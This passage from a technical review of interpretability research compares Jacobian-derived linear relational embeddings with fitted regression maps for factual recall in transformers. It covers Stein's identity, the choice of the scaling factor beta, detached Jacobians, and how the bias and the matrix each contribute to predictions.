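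In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) chose a target closer to the original one. They fitted an affine map from the subject state to the row of the decoder head's matrix for the first token of the true answer. The loss was one minus the cosine similarity between the map's output and that row, so only direction counted. They then ranked the output against the rows for every token in the vocabulary. No subject appeared in both the training and test sets, and the facts came from a list compiled with the language model Claude.

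| Category | Subjects | Right token ranked first, range over five models | Mean reciprocal rank, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 58–66% | 0.69 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 47–59% | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 37–59% | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 45–55% | 0.55 |
| Films | 442 | 33–46% | 0.44 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The five models range from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. The scores come from the best layer for each model and category, which inflates them a little. A second test used T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts, and kept only facts that each model could recall. The right token came first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

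Ravfogel and colleagues say that the Jacobian method had found no linear encoding of this kind, and they credit their success to having more examples per relation and to the cosine loss. They also consider their target stricter than the original, because the map has to reach the output vocabulary directly and not just a state that the decoder head then processes. This is debatable because, apart from its normalization step, the decoder head also scores tokens by comparing a vector with the same rows.

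The amount of data is probably the more important difference, but they didn't run the Jacobian method on their own subjects, so we can't tell which relations it would have missed. Some relations may be hard for both methods. Occupation was one of the weaker relations for people in Qwen3-14B, and the Jacobian maps for occupation in GPT-J agreed with the model less than half the time.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, ran both methods on the same 47 relations in GPT-J. Separate Jacobian maps, each estimated from eight examples, had a mean accuracy of 0.41 and contained about 788 million parameters in total. The trained alternative was a tensor network, here a small set of shared arrays that turns a vector for each relation into a matrix. The arrays compress the subject and object states to at most 300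 dimensions each, so all 47 matrices have to reuse the same few directions. Networks with under a million parameters were clearly more accurate than the Jacobian maps.

Those higher scores are on the training facts. With a quarter of the facts held out, the tensor network did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations, and worse in the other 13. On an extended set of 79 relations, its mean score on held-out facts was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the constant guess. The 0.42 isn't comparable to the Jacobian's 0.41, because the two numbers cover different relations.

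In the one comparison on unseen relations, Christ and colleagues held out 20 whole relations, trained the network on the others, and had it generate matrices for the missing ones. It beat the Jacobian maps on 12 of the 20, although those maps were estimated from examples of the relation. It succeeded only on relations so similar to a training relation that their matrices were almost interchangeable.

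The scoring also favored the trained network. Christ and colleagues compared predictions with the true object, whereas the 2023 study compared them with the model's own prediction. A perfect copy of GPT-J would therefore lose a point wherever GPT-J is wrong, while a network trained on true answers can still get those cases right.

### What the model uses

As the example of birthplaces and trumpets showed, a fitted map that does well on new subjects may still rely on information that the model does not use. We can say more precisely when this happens.

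Suppose the object state is exactly affine in the subject state, o = As + b, and the rest of the prompt doesn't vary. Least squares then recovers A, given more independent examples than dimensions. If birthplace doesn't affect A's output, it doesn't affect the fitted map's output either, however strongly birthplace and instrument are correlated in the sample. The objection to probes therefore doesn't apply to every fit.

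It does apply when there are too few subjects, which is usual. The largest of the 47 relations has 994 subjects, against 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J. With so few subjects, least squares determines A only for the directions in which the sampled subjects differ, and it can't fully separate properties that usually go together in the sample. Ravfogel and colleagues had about 690 people to train on, and their maps have about 4.2 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Valer and colleagues avoided this shortage, with more than 6,000 training sentences per dataset against at most 4,096 dimensions.

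A second problem remains with any amount of data. The object state depends on the other hidden states in the prompt as well as on s. Call these c, and suppose that

o = As + Bc.

The Jacobian with respect to s is A, because it holds c fixed. The least-squares slope is

A + B Cov(c, s) Cov(s)⁻¹.

The extra term is omitted-variable bias. It matters here because c also varies with the subject. The state at "Miles" differs from the state at "Cat", and by the middle layers, attention may already have copied something about Davis to the final "the". A regression from s to o attributes this information to s, although changing s at that layer would no longer affect it. The fitted map may therefore predict better than the Jacobian map but describe less accurately what the model does with s.

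The probe of Valer and colleagues is further removed from the model's computation, since its input is a hidden state from a run without the question, which never occurs in the run that produces the answer. Still, the probe tracks the model's answers and not just the true labels. Llama judged subjectivity no better than a constant guess, with an F1 score of 0.63 against the true labels, yet the probe matched Llama's answers at 0.88. The hidden state must therefore contain information that predicts the model's mistakes, whether or not the model uses it.

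The best evidence for a fitted map comes from intervening with it. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in a small transformer that they trained on random facts. Each of 4,096 subjects had one randomly chosen attribute per relation, so knowing one attribute didn't help predict another. They fitted a linear map for each relation and used its inverse to edit a subject's vector so that it encoded a different attribute. In models large enough to learn the facts, the answer for that relation changed to match and the answers for other relations mostly stayed the same, which shows that the fitted maps captured directions this model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't run this intervention in pretrained models, and they describe their evidence there as correlational.

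### Where averaged slopes and fitted slopes coincide

If the rest of the prompt is fixed, the two methods agree when F is affine. By Stein's identity, they also agree for a nonlinear F if the subject states follow a Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues apply this identity to the Jacobian lens, and the same argument covers relations.

Start with one dimension. Let p(s) be the density of the subject states, with mean μ and variance σ². Integration by parts gives the average slope as

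∫ F′(s) p(s) ds = −∫ F(s) p′(s) ds,

provided that F(s)p(s) goes to zero at both ends. This step moves the derivative from F, which is complicated, to p. For a Gaussian density,

p′(s) = −[(s − μ)/σ²] p(s).

Substituting this on the right gives

average slope = mean of F(s)(s − μ)/σ² = Cov(F, s) / Var(s),

which is the slope of the least-squares line. In many dimensions, the same steps give

mean of J = Cov(F(s), s) Cov(s)⁻¹.

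So for Gaussian states, the average of F's local derivatives equals the slope of the best affine fit to the whole distribution. This holds however curved F is, within mild limits on how fast it grows. In the opening example, s + 0.1 sin(50s), the average slope over a wide Gaussian is almost exactly 1, but estimating it accurately takes far more than eight points.

For other distributions, Yan and colleagues derive the exact difference. The quantity ∇ log p(s), called the score, equals −Cov(s)⁻¹(s − μ) for a Gaussian. For any other smooth density, we can write

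∇ log p(s) = −Cov(s)⁻¹(s − μ) + r(s),

where r(s) is the departure from the Gaussian form. The same integration by parts then gives

least-squares slope − average Jacobian = mean of [F(s) − F̄] r(s)ᵀ,

where F̄ is the mean of F. The difference is zero if the states are Gaussian, because r is zero, and also if F is affine. It can be large only when F is curved and the distribution is far from Gaussian.

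The function s³ illustrates the effect. Suppose s is symmetric around 0 and has variance 1. The average slope is then always 3, while the least-squares slope equals the mean of s⁴. This mean is the kurtosis of s, which measures how heavy the tails are.

| Distribution of s | Average slope of s³ | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely points, −1 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |
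| Laplace, with heavier tails | 3 | 6 |

This explains the earlier example with s³ at the points 1 and 3, where the slopes were 15 and 13. Moving the center from 0 to 2 adds 12 to both slopes, so the gap between them stays at 2.

Ostrow and colleagues object to this use of Stein's identity because transformer hidden states are not Gaussian. Some coordinates have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They are right that the exact equality does not hold for such states, but the correction term already accounts for this. The size of the correction has to be measured. Yan and colleagues measured the errors in Qwen3-8B and found that both the non-Gaussian error and the curvature error shrink as the source layer approaches the final layer. This is expected, since less computation remains and F becomes simpler.

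However, their formula for the total error is flawed because it adds the squared error of the best affine fit, measured in the object state, to the squared size of the difference between two matrices, which has different units. If G is the difference between the slopes and both maps have the least-squares intercept, the extra error is the mean of ‖G(s − μ)‖². A large difference in slope therefore adds little error in directions where subjects hardly vary.

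### Eight subjects of one kind

Stein's identity applies to a whole distribution, but a relational embedding uses only eight subjects from it. Eight Jacobians still give an estimate of the average Jacobian in every direction, though a noisy one. The least-squares formula requires the inverse of Cov(s), which doesn't exist when Cov(s) is estimated from eight subjects. If the states are close enough to Gaussian, averaging Jacobians can therefore estimate the least-squares slope when there are too few subjects to fit it directly.

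Restricting the subjects to one kind probably helps. Musicians differ from one another less than arbitrary words do, so F is likely to be closer to linear across them. The enormous activations may also matter less, because a coordinate that is huge but nearly the same for every musician adds almost nothing to the covariance.

But subjects of one kind can form clusters. If athletes' states separate cleanly by sport, the distribution looks more like the two points in the table than like a Gaussian. F could be nearly flat within each cluster and change steeply between them. The Jacobians, all computed inside clusters, would then miss most of the change that a fitted map captures.

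The methods also differ in which directions they estimate well. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can be prominent in an averaged Jacobian while accounting for almost none of the variation in hidden states. A regression on limited data mostly captures directions in which the subjects vary a lot. If the instrument is a faint component of s that later layers amplify, eight or even a hundred examples may not reveal it, while the derivative does. Conversely, a property may vary greatly between subjects and affect the model's output differently in each context, in which case averaging Jacobians would cancel much of its effect.

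There is a simple check for such cancellation. For a direction v, Ostrow and colleagues compare the length of the average response with the average length of the responses:

‖mean of Jᵢv‖ / mean of ‖Jᵢv‖.

The ratio, computed here without the original method's additional averaging over later token positions, is 1 when all the reference subjects respond alike and 0 when their responses cancel out. Computing it for a relation's eight Jacobians would indicate how far to trust their average. Eight unrelated responses of equal length would still give a ratio of about 0.35 by chance, so only values well above that count as agreement.

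Another option is to keep the averaging and change the derivatives. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of files on Hugging Face, includes matched pairs of standard Jacobian lenses and R-lenses for eight models. The R-lens uses the same estimator with a modified backward pass. The R stands for RelP, not regression. The modification comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which replaces some exact derivatives with other coefficients to reduce noise. If erratic local slopes are the main weakness of relational maps, the same change might improve the maps without any fitting.

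### A fair comparison

Only the 2023 study gave regression and the Jacobian map the same number of examples, and it used at most eight. A better experiment would use one model, one layer and several relations, each with at least 500 facts that the model knows. It would set aside 100 subjects per relation for testing, including some whose objects don't appear in the training facts. Both methods would then use the same 8, 16, 32 and eventually 400 training subjects.

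The regression should be regularized by penalizing large weights, with the strength of the penalty chosen on training subjects only. Both maps should use the least-squares intercept and be free to rescale W, so that any remaining difference comes from the matrix. Each map would be judged by how often its prediction matches the model's own top token. The amount of computation is manageable. With the Jacobian-vector products that Rohweder and colleagues use, 400 reference subjects and 100 test subjects require 40,000 products per relation, and the regression needs only one forward pass per subject.

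With eight subjects, the Jacobian map should score higher than the regression. If the regression catches up as subjects are added and then levels off at the same score, the derivatives had already found about the best linear map available. If the regression pulls ahead, a second round of fitting can distinguish between two possible reasons. The experimenter copies each subject's state into the other subjects' prompts, runs the remaining layers, and fits the regression to the resulting object states, so that s no longer varies with the rest of the prompt. If the regression loses its lead, the lead came from information elsewhere in the prompt. If it keeps the lead, the model responds to s in a way that a linear map can describe but the averaged Jacobian missed.

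## Why the estimated slope is too small and how it is scaled

The averaged Jacobian, W, usually underestimates how much the object state changes when one subject replaces another. Hernandez and colleagues correct for this by multiplying W by a scaling factor, β, which makes their map βWs + b. For GPT-J they set β to 2.25. If o were an exactly affine function of s, and nothing else in the prompt varied, the right value would be 1.

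They attribute the problem to layer normalization, which discards the length of s before the attention and MLP components use s, and the length of o before the decoder head scores tokens. Scaling the input therefore doesn't scale the output by a matching amount, so the Jacobian can give the right direction of change in o but the wrong amount. Xia and Kalita write that their own results support this explanation.

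### Measuring the shortfall

Let s₁ be the subject state for Miles Davis and s₂ the one for Cat Stevens. Moving in a straight line from s₁ to s₂ and adding up the effect of the exact Jacobian at every point gives the exact change in the object state:

F(s₂) − F(s₁) = ∫ F′(s) ds.

The map uses the same matrix W all the way along and predicts a change of W(s₂ − s₁). Hernandez and colleagues compare the two with a single number. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the true change, then

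underestimation ratio = ‖F(s₂) − F(s₁)‖ / [u · W(s₂ − s₁)].

The integral is easy to obtain because it equals the difference between two object states. They report the ratio for four relations in GPT-J.

| Relation | Underestimation ratio |
|---|---|
| Sport of a professional athlete | 2.5 ± 1.0 |
| Capital of a country | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
| Category of an object | 3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 4.3 ± 1.0 |

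All four ratios are above 2.25, the chosen value of β, possibly because errors in direction also increase the ratio. Its denominator includes only the part of the predicted change that lies along the true change. If W predicts a change of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees to the true one, the ratio is 2, even though W isn't too small. In general, if the angle is φ, the multiplier that brings the predicted change closest to the true one is the ratio times cos²φ. With a ratio of 4.2 and an angle of 45 degrees, that multiplier is 2.1.

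Normalization probably explains only part of the shortfall. The step that normalizes o comes after F, so it can't affect these ratios. To see the effect of normalizing s, suppose two subject states have equal length and are separated by an angle θ. Normalization divides both by the same number, so the true change is proportional to s₂ − s₁. The derivative at s₁ ignores movement along s₁, which only changes the length. The estimated change is therefore too small by a factor of 1/cos²(θ/2), which is 1.3 at 60 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees. A factor of 4 requires an angle of 120 degrees, and two countries' states are unlikely to be that different. Derivatives taken at a third country's state, if it is equally similar to both, don't have this shortfall. The model normalizes its states again in every layer, so small effects could accumulate, but the attention and MLP components offer another explanation.

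### Saturation

For example, suppose F(s) = tanh(2s), which rises steeply around s = 0 and flattens out near s = −1 and s = 1, where the two subjects are.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| F at the two subjects | −0.96 and 0.96 |
| Derivative at each subject | 0.14 |
| Slope of the line between them | 0.96 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 6.8 |
| Derivative halfway between them, at s = 0 | 2 |

The average of the two derivatives is 0.14, so the unscaled map predicts 0.14 at s = 1, where the true value is 0.96. Almost all the change occurs between the two subjects, where the method computes no derivative. Adding a reference subject at s = 0 raises the average slope to 0.76 and lowers the ratio to 1.3. By Stein's identity, the average would be right if subject states were Gaussian, because enough of them would lie on the steep part.

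Attention can saturate in a similar way. If a head divides its attention between two positions, with weights p and 1 − p, the derivative of p with respect to the difference between their attention scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the head is evenly split and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When nearly all the weight is on one position, a small change in s barely changes the weights, though a different subject might move nearly all of the weight to the other position.

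Derivatives are therefore small where the model's output is already settled. The 2023 procedure tends to select such cases, because it keeps only facts that GPT-J completes correctly and puts seven example sentences before each one. Saturation would also explain why the shortfall varies between relations, since the shortfall would depend on how close each relation's subjects are to the flat parts of F.

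The Jacobian leaves out information about the subject that reaches the output without passing through s. A scaling factor can also partly make up for this omission, but the slope for s then includes an effect that comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

### Choosing β

Hernandez and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 5 in GPT-J. The table gives the mean faithfulness over all relations and the correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations. Causality is the success rate of edits made by inverting the map.

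| β | Mean faithfulness | Correlation with causality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

At β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject. As β increases, faithfulness rises steeply, levels off at around β = 2, and then declines slowly.

They chose β = 2.25 because it gave the highest correlation between faithfulness and causality, 0.84, compared with 0.58 without scaling. Faithfulness was equally high at 2 and 2.5, so choosing β this way did not reduce it. However, they also cite the 0.84 as evidence that maps which edit the model successfully are faithful to it, and this evidence is weaker because they picked β to maximize the correlation. Causality is 0.81 at every β because the edit formula does not include β.

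Rohweder and colleagues explain the rise in faithfulness by dividing the prediction into an anchor, which is the same for every subject, and a term that depends on the subject. Without scaling, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchor for capital cities gives Paris a score of 5 and Oslo a score of 2, and that the subject term for Norway adds 0 to Paris and 2 to Oslo. At β = 1, Paris wins 5 to 4. At β = 2, which doubles the subject term, Oslo wins 6 to 5. The decoder head's normalization divides both scores by the same number, so it doesn't change the winner.

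On this view, β sets the relative size of the subject term and the constant term, and the value that best predicts the right token may not be the one that corrects the slope. In OLMo-3-7B, even at β = 3, the scaled subject term was only about 0.8 times as long as the constant term for two relations about countries, and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for two about athletes.

The best β also depends on the data. Xia and Kalita applied the same formula to GPT-J and found that β = 7 was optimal for the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 categories of 50 word pairs each. This is three times the 2023 value for the same model. Many of the categories concern word forms, such as plurals, and for these they found that Ws predicts the answer almost as well without the bias. A large β suits such relations because it makes the bias matter less.

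Later studies have therefore let β vary more. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* uses a separate β for each relation so that a shared value doesn't put some relations at a disadvantage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a language model without attention, searches over β together with the layer and the rank of the Jacobian. Rohweder and colleagues choose among six values from 0.5 to 5 for each relation. They describe this as the original protocol, but the 2023 paper uses one β per model and lists 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

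### Two formulas with the same β

Hernandez and colleagues scale only the term Ws and leave the bias as it was. Written out over the reference subjects, their map is

βWs + b = mean of [F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(βs − sᵢ)].

This equals the unscaled map applied to a subject state β times as long. Rohweder and colleagues also rescale the bias, so that β multiplies the difference between the new subject and each reference subject:

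βWs + b_β = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)], where b_β = mean of [F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ].

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

(β − 1) × mean of Jᵢsᵢ.

Both formulas give the averaged tangent at β = 1, but at β = 2.25 they differ by 1.25 times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ.

For example, with one variable and one reference subject, let s₀ = 4, F(s₀) = 3 and the slope be 0.5, so the tangent is 0.5s + 1. With β = 2, the 2023 formula gives s + 1, which is 5 at the reference subject instead of the true value, 3. The 2026 formula gives s − 1, which is 3 there. The gap is (2 − 1) × 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both formulas double the slope, but the 2023 formula keeps the line's value fixed at s = 0, far from any subject, while the 2026 formula keeps it fixed at the reference subject.

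In a transformer, the gap is the same vector for every subject, so both formulas predict the same difference between the object states of Davis and Stevens. But the extra vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so it can change which token scores highest for either subject. Because the decoder head normalizes the total, the extra vector also changes how much the subject-specific part affects the scores.

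The extra vector reflects what the reference subjects have in common. Rohweder and colleagues decoded the mean of Jᵢsᵢ for eight French people, using the prompt "is known for", and got tokens such as "La", "Une" and "fils". These are French words, but the correct answer to a question about native language would be "French". The 2023 formula adds more of this shared material as β grows. For a subject close to the average reference subject, this addition is nearly the whole effect of scaling, whereas scaling with the 2026 formula leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

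The measured shortfall is in the changes between subjects, which justifies scaling those changes but not shifting all the predictions. This favors the 2026 formula in principle, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts more tokens correctly, and Rohweder and colleagues report scores only for their own version. The shared material could sometimes help, for instance by favoring city names over other words.

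The newer formula also has a weakness. The averaged tangent already contains an error that depends on how the Jacobians vary with the subject states, and scaling the whole difference term multiplies this error by β. We can avoid both problems with the formula

mean of F(sᵢ) + βW(s − s̄),

where s̄ is the mean reference state. A subject at s̄ then gets exactly the mean object state, whatever the value of β.

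The same value of β, such as 3, produces different maps in the two formulas, so interpreting a published value requires knowing which formula was used. As β grows, the 2023 prediction approaches the one from Ws alone, while the 2026 prediction approaches the one from Ws minus the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. With no constant term, as in the Jacobian lens, β does not affect the ranking of tokens.

### Whether scaling makes it a fitted map

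Computing the map from the model's derivatives was meant to avoid training, but choosing β by its scores reintroduces some fitting. In GPT-J, scaling raises mean faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59, so more than a quarter of the final score depends on a number that does not come from the derivatives.

However, the scaling factor is a single number, so it can't encode facts about individual musicians. It changes the length of Ws by the same proportion for every musician and can't turn Ws towards a different instrument. The 2023 study also used one value for all relations, and the unscaled map was already far more faithful than the constant answer.

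Scaling also fails when the direction is wrong. Rohweder and colleagues tested a country-to-currency map in OLMo-3-7B on ten countries. The map produced the right currency for one country at β = 3 and for none at β = 5 or β = 10.

The objection is stronger when researchers choose β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they then test on. Holding out some subjects for testing would avoid this, but the smallest relations have few to spare.

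The reference subjects could supply β instead. Eight of them form 28 pairs, and the object states for all of them are already available. Write Δs and Δo for the differences between the two subject states and the two object states in a pair. Then the value that best matches the predicted changes to the true ones is

β = Σ (Δo · WΔs) / Σ ‖WΔs‖²,

summed over the pairs. Computing W for each pair from the other six subjects would prevent a Jacobian from helping to predict its own subject. This is still a fit, but of one number and without any test subjects. It minimizes the error in the object state, so it may not give the highest faithfulness.

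A β above 1, however it is chosen, changes what the map describes. The average response to a small change in the Davis state is W times that change, not 2.25W times it. The scaled map approximates the much larger step from one musician to another. Its directions still come from the model's local responses, but its size comes from comparing predictions with the model's answers.

### Holding the nonlinear parts fixed

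Another way to deal with normalization and saturation is to change the derivative itself. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes what he calls a detached Jacobian. It treats three things as constants during differentiation, at the values they have for the current input:

- the number by which each normalization step divides
- the gates in the MLPs, which multiply a signal by a number that depends on the input
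- the attention weights.

The remaining computation is a chain of matrix multiplications. In models whose layers add no constants, multiplying each input embedding by its own detached Jacobian and summing the results reproduces the model's final state without a bias term.

For example, the Swish function, which some models use in their MLPs, is x times sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881. Holding the sigmoid fixed at this value gives the line 0.881x, while the tangent there is 1.091x − 0.420.

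| x | Swish | Sigmoid held fixed | Ordinary tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |

Both lines are exact at x = 2. The ordinary tangent needs a constant to achieve this, but it is more accurate nearby.

Golden tested the method on models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction differed from the true output by about one part in a million. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ with more precise arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the inputs was not close to the true output, but that comparison leaves out the bias. A first-order approximation that includes its bias is also exact at the input where it is computed. The small error therefore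 confirms the algebra but isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear.

A linear relational embedding has to use the same matrix for every subject in a relation, but the detached Jacobian is different for each subject. For Miles Davis, it contains the attention weights, gates and normalization factors from processing his name. These values are different for Cat Stevens, so the matrix is too. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian changes greatly even a short distance from the original input, and that every new sequence requires a new one. The method handles the model's nonlinearity by changing the matrix with the input, which a linear relational embedding can't do.

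We could also average detached Jacobians over the eight reference subjects, which in some cases would remove the need for β. In the saturation example, we can write tanh(2s) as s times a factor and hold the factor fixed. The resulting slope is 0.96 at both −1 and 1, which equals the slope between them. The slopes match only because the function's values at those two points are proportional to s. With subjects at 1 and 2, both on the flat part, the true slope between them is 0.035, but the average slope with the factor held fixed is 0.73, about 20 times too steep. Ordinary derivatives average 0.07, about twice the true slope.

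## What the matrix and the bias each contribute

The estimated map adds a vector that is the same for every subject to one that changes with the subject. With the bias rescaled as Rohweder and colleagues rescale it, the prediction is

βWs + b_β = mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

The first term on the right is the anchor. For capital cities, it is the average of the reference countries' object states, each of which decodes to a different capital. The other term, the subject term, adjusts this average for how the new country differs from the references.

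As in the earlier example of Paris and Oslo, the anchor and the subject term each add to a token's score. Let a be the anchor, d the subject term before scaling, and u the row of the decoder head's matrix for a given token. For Norway, "Oslo" beats "Paris" if

β (u_Oslo − u_Paris) · d > (u_Paris − u_Oslo) · a.

The right-hand side, the anchor's lead for Paris, is the same for every subject. If β is too small, whichever token leads in the anchor becomes the top prediction for many countries.

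There is some freedom in where to divide the map. The amount β × mean of Jᵢsᵢ is also the same for every subject, so we can count it as part of the anchor, which then equals b_β and leaves βWs as the subject term. But βWs has a constant part too. If s̄ is the mean subject state,

Ws = Ws̄ + W(s − s̄),

and Ws̄ is the same for every subject. Removing the bias therefore replaces one constant with another, and the new one may still favor the right kind of answer.

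### Removing the bias or the matrix

Xia and Kalita removed the matrix W and the bias b in turn, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Its 40 relations cover inflection (society, societies), derivation (happy, happiness), encyclopedic knowledge (the color of a thing) and word meaning (synonyms and antonyms). They excluded two relations because of preprocessing problems. For each of the others, they estimated W and b from eight prompts and measured how often each variant's top token matched the model's own. In GPT-J, they tried subject states from layers 3 to 9, kept the best layer and averaged four runs.

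They then repeated the experiment in Llama-7b, whose layers apply attention and the MLP one after the other, while GPT-J's apply them in parallel. The pattern was similar. They also tested plurals and colors in Llama-7b in eight languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from long strings of suffixes. The plural scores below are averages for German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

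| Variant | Formula | 14 morphological relations, GPT-J | Other relations, GPT-J | Plurals, Llama-7b | Colors of things, Llama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | βWs + b | 95% | 61% | 68% | 70% |
| Matrix only | Ws | 90% | 40% | 56% | 19% |
| Bias only | s + b | – | – | – | 45% |

The researchers plotted the other bias-only results without giving averages. The bias-only variant failed on morphology and did better on the relations where dropping the bias reduced performance most. They conclude that multiplying by W contributes most for word forms, while adding b contributes most for colors.

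The five-point gap on morphology probably understates the bias's contribution. In GPT-J they used β = 7, which makes the affine map resemble Ws even when b is useful. The average also covers only 14 of the 19 morphological relations they tested. The missing five are probably the relations that add a prefix or start from an -ing form, which they name as exceptions to the pattern. With a prefix, nearly every answer starts with the same token. The answers in the "over-" relation have only four different first tokens, compared with 47 for plurals. Only the first token counts towards the score, so a constant vector can do well on such relations.

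First-token scoring creates another problem for suffixes. If a model splits "righteousness" into "righteous" and "ness", a map that only copies the subject is scored as correct. Christ and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-J, where a map estimated for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Xia and Kalita counted how often the top prediction of Ws was the full derived form.

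| Relation | Correct form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in -tion | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in -ness | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The paper describes these counts as a consistent preference for correct forms, but this isn't true of -ness, where the matrix mostly returned the stem. The plurals are much better evidence because the matrix alone turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women", which copying the stem can't explain.

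*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) provides little evidence about how language models represent morphology, and so little independent support for maps without a bias. The paper extended the same test set to at least 100 pairs per relation and looked for a matrix that sends the joined vectors of two words to zero exactly when the words are related. It found perfect solutions for all 20 morphological relations and none of the 20 others, in the embedding method GloVe and two language models. However, a joined pair of GloVe vectors has 600 coordinates, and none of these morphological relations has many more than 200 pairs. With so few one-to-one pairs, a perfect solution would almost certainly exist even if the vectors were random.

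The failure of the bias-only variant is also weaker evidence than it seems. The variant computes s + b, which leaves s in its early- or middle-layer form, and the decoder head can't recover the subject word well from that form. The variant would therefore fail to produce "societies" even if b contained everything needed to make a noun plural.

Within a single layer, adding a vector can change a word's inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They took the average hidden state of words ending in -ing, subtracted the average for words ending in -ed, and added a multiple of the difference to the state of a word such as "jumped". In most models, a linear classifier then usually labeled the word as an -ing form. They didn't test whether the model would then write "jumping", but the result suggests that a constant vector could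 supply the ending while the matrix maps the word's state from an early layer to the output.

The 45% score for colors is hard to interpret without knowing how well b does alone, because there are few colors and always guessing the most common one might account for much of the score. Hernandez and colleagues tested b alone in GPT-J by setting β = 0, and it matched the model 17% of the time on average over their 47 relations.

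Xia and Kalita also projected predictions and true object states onto a plane. They concluded that W arranges the predictions similarly to the true object states, while b accounts for most of the shift that moves them to the right place. But they defined the plane by b and one random direction, so the plot was bound to make the bias look important. The plane contains all of b but captures, on average, only about 1/4,000 of the squared length of the part of W's contribution that is perpendicular to b.

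### Combining the anchor of one relation with the matrix of another

Rohweder and colleagues kept one relation's anchor, b_β, but replaced that relation's subject term with another relation's term for the same subject. If the answer still fits the anchor's relation, the anchor must provide most of the information about which relation is meant.

The swap requires two relations that share their subjects and have maps that work reasonably well. Two pairs in the 2023 dataset qualified: the capital and the largest city of a country, and the sport and the playing position of an athlete. A country is informative only if its capital is not its largest city, as in Australia, and only nine such countries were available. The researchers added others from a list of sovereign states and kept those for which OLMo-3-7B correctly named both cities, for a total of 22. They read the subject's representation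 at layer 17 and set β to 3.

| Answer sought | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The test in the first row combines the anchor from prompts about capitals with the matrix from prompts about largest cities. For Australia, a hit means the result decodes to Canberra, not Sydney. Of the 12 countries that the ordinary map got right, 11 stayed right after the swap. In the opposite direction, eight of 12 stayed right.

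The anchor alone was almost certain to score near zero on countries, since one constant answer can be right for at most one of them. The zeros still show that the correct answers in the other columns depend on the subject term. In a further control, the researchers replaced each subject's term with that of a different subject, computed from a neutral prompt. This scored zero for countries and no better than the anchor alone for athletes.

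A constant vector, the anchor, can determine whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney because its scores are added to those from the subject term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchor for capitals adds 3 to Canberra, Ottawa and every other capital, and that the subject term for Australia adds 4 to both Canberra and Sydney. Canberra then scores 7, Sydney 4 and Ottawa 3. With an anchor that favors largest cities, the same subject term would produce Sydney. In this sense, the anchor selects the relation by raising the scores of all its usual answers, and the matrix supplies the subject by raising the scores of whatever the model associates with Australia.

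In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a similar split among the attention heads of Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each head adds directly to the score of each token. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read from the subject and raise tokens such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is. Both groups raise "Italy". The subject heads raise "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country.

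These two kinds of head would produce roughly the result of the swap. A head that doesn't use the subject adds the same vector to every object state, so its output goes into the anchor, and its derivative with respect to s is close to zero. A head that extracts the same facts about Australia for any question contributes similarly to W under both relations. The division is incomplete, because Pythia also has heads that do both, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

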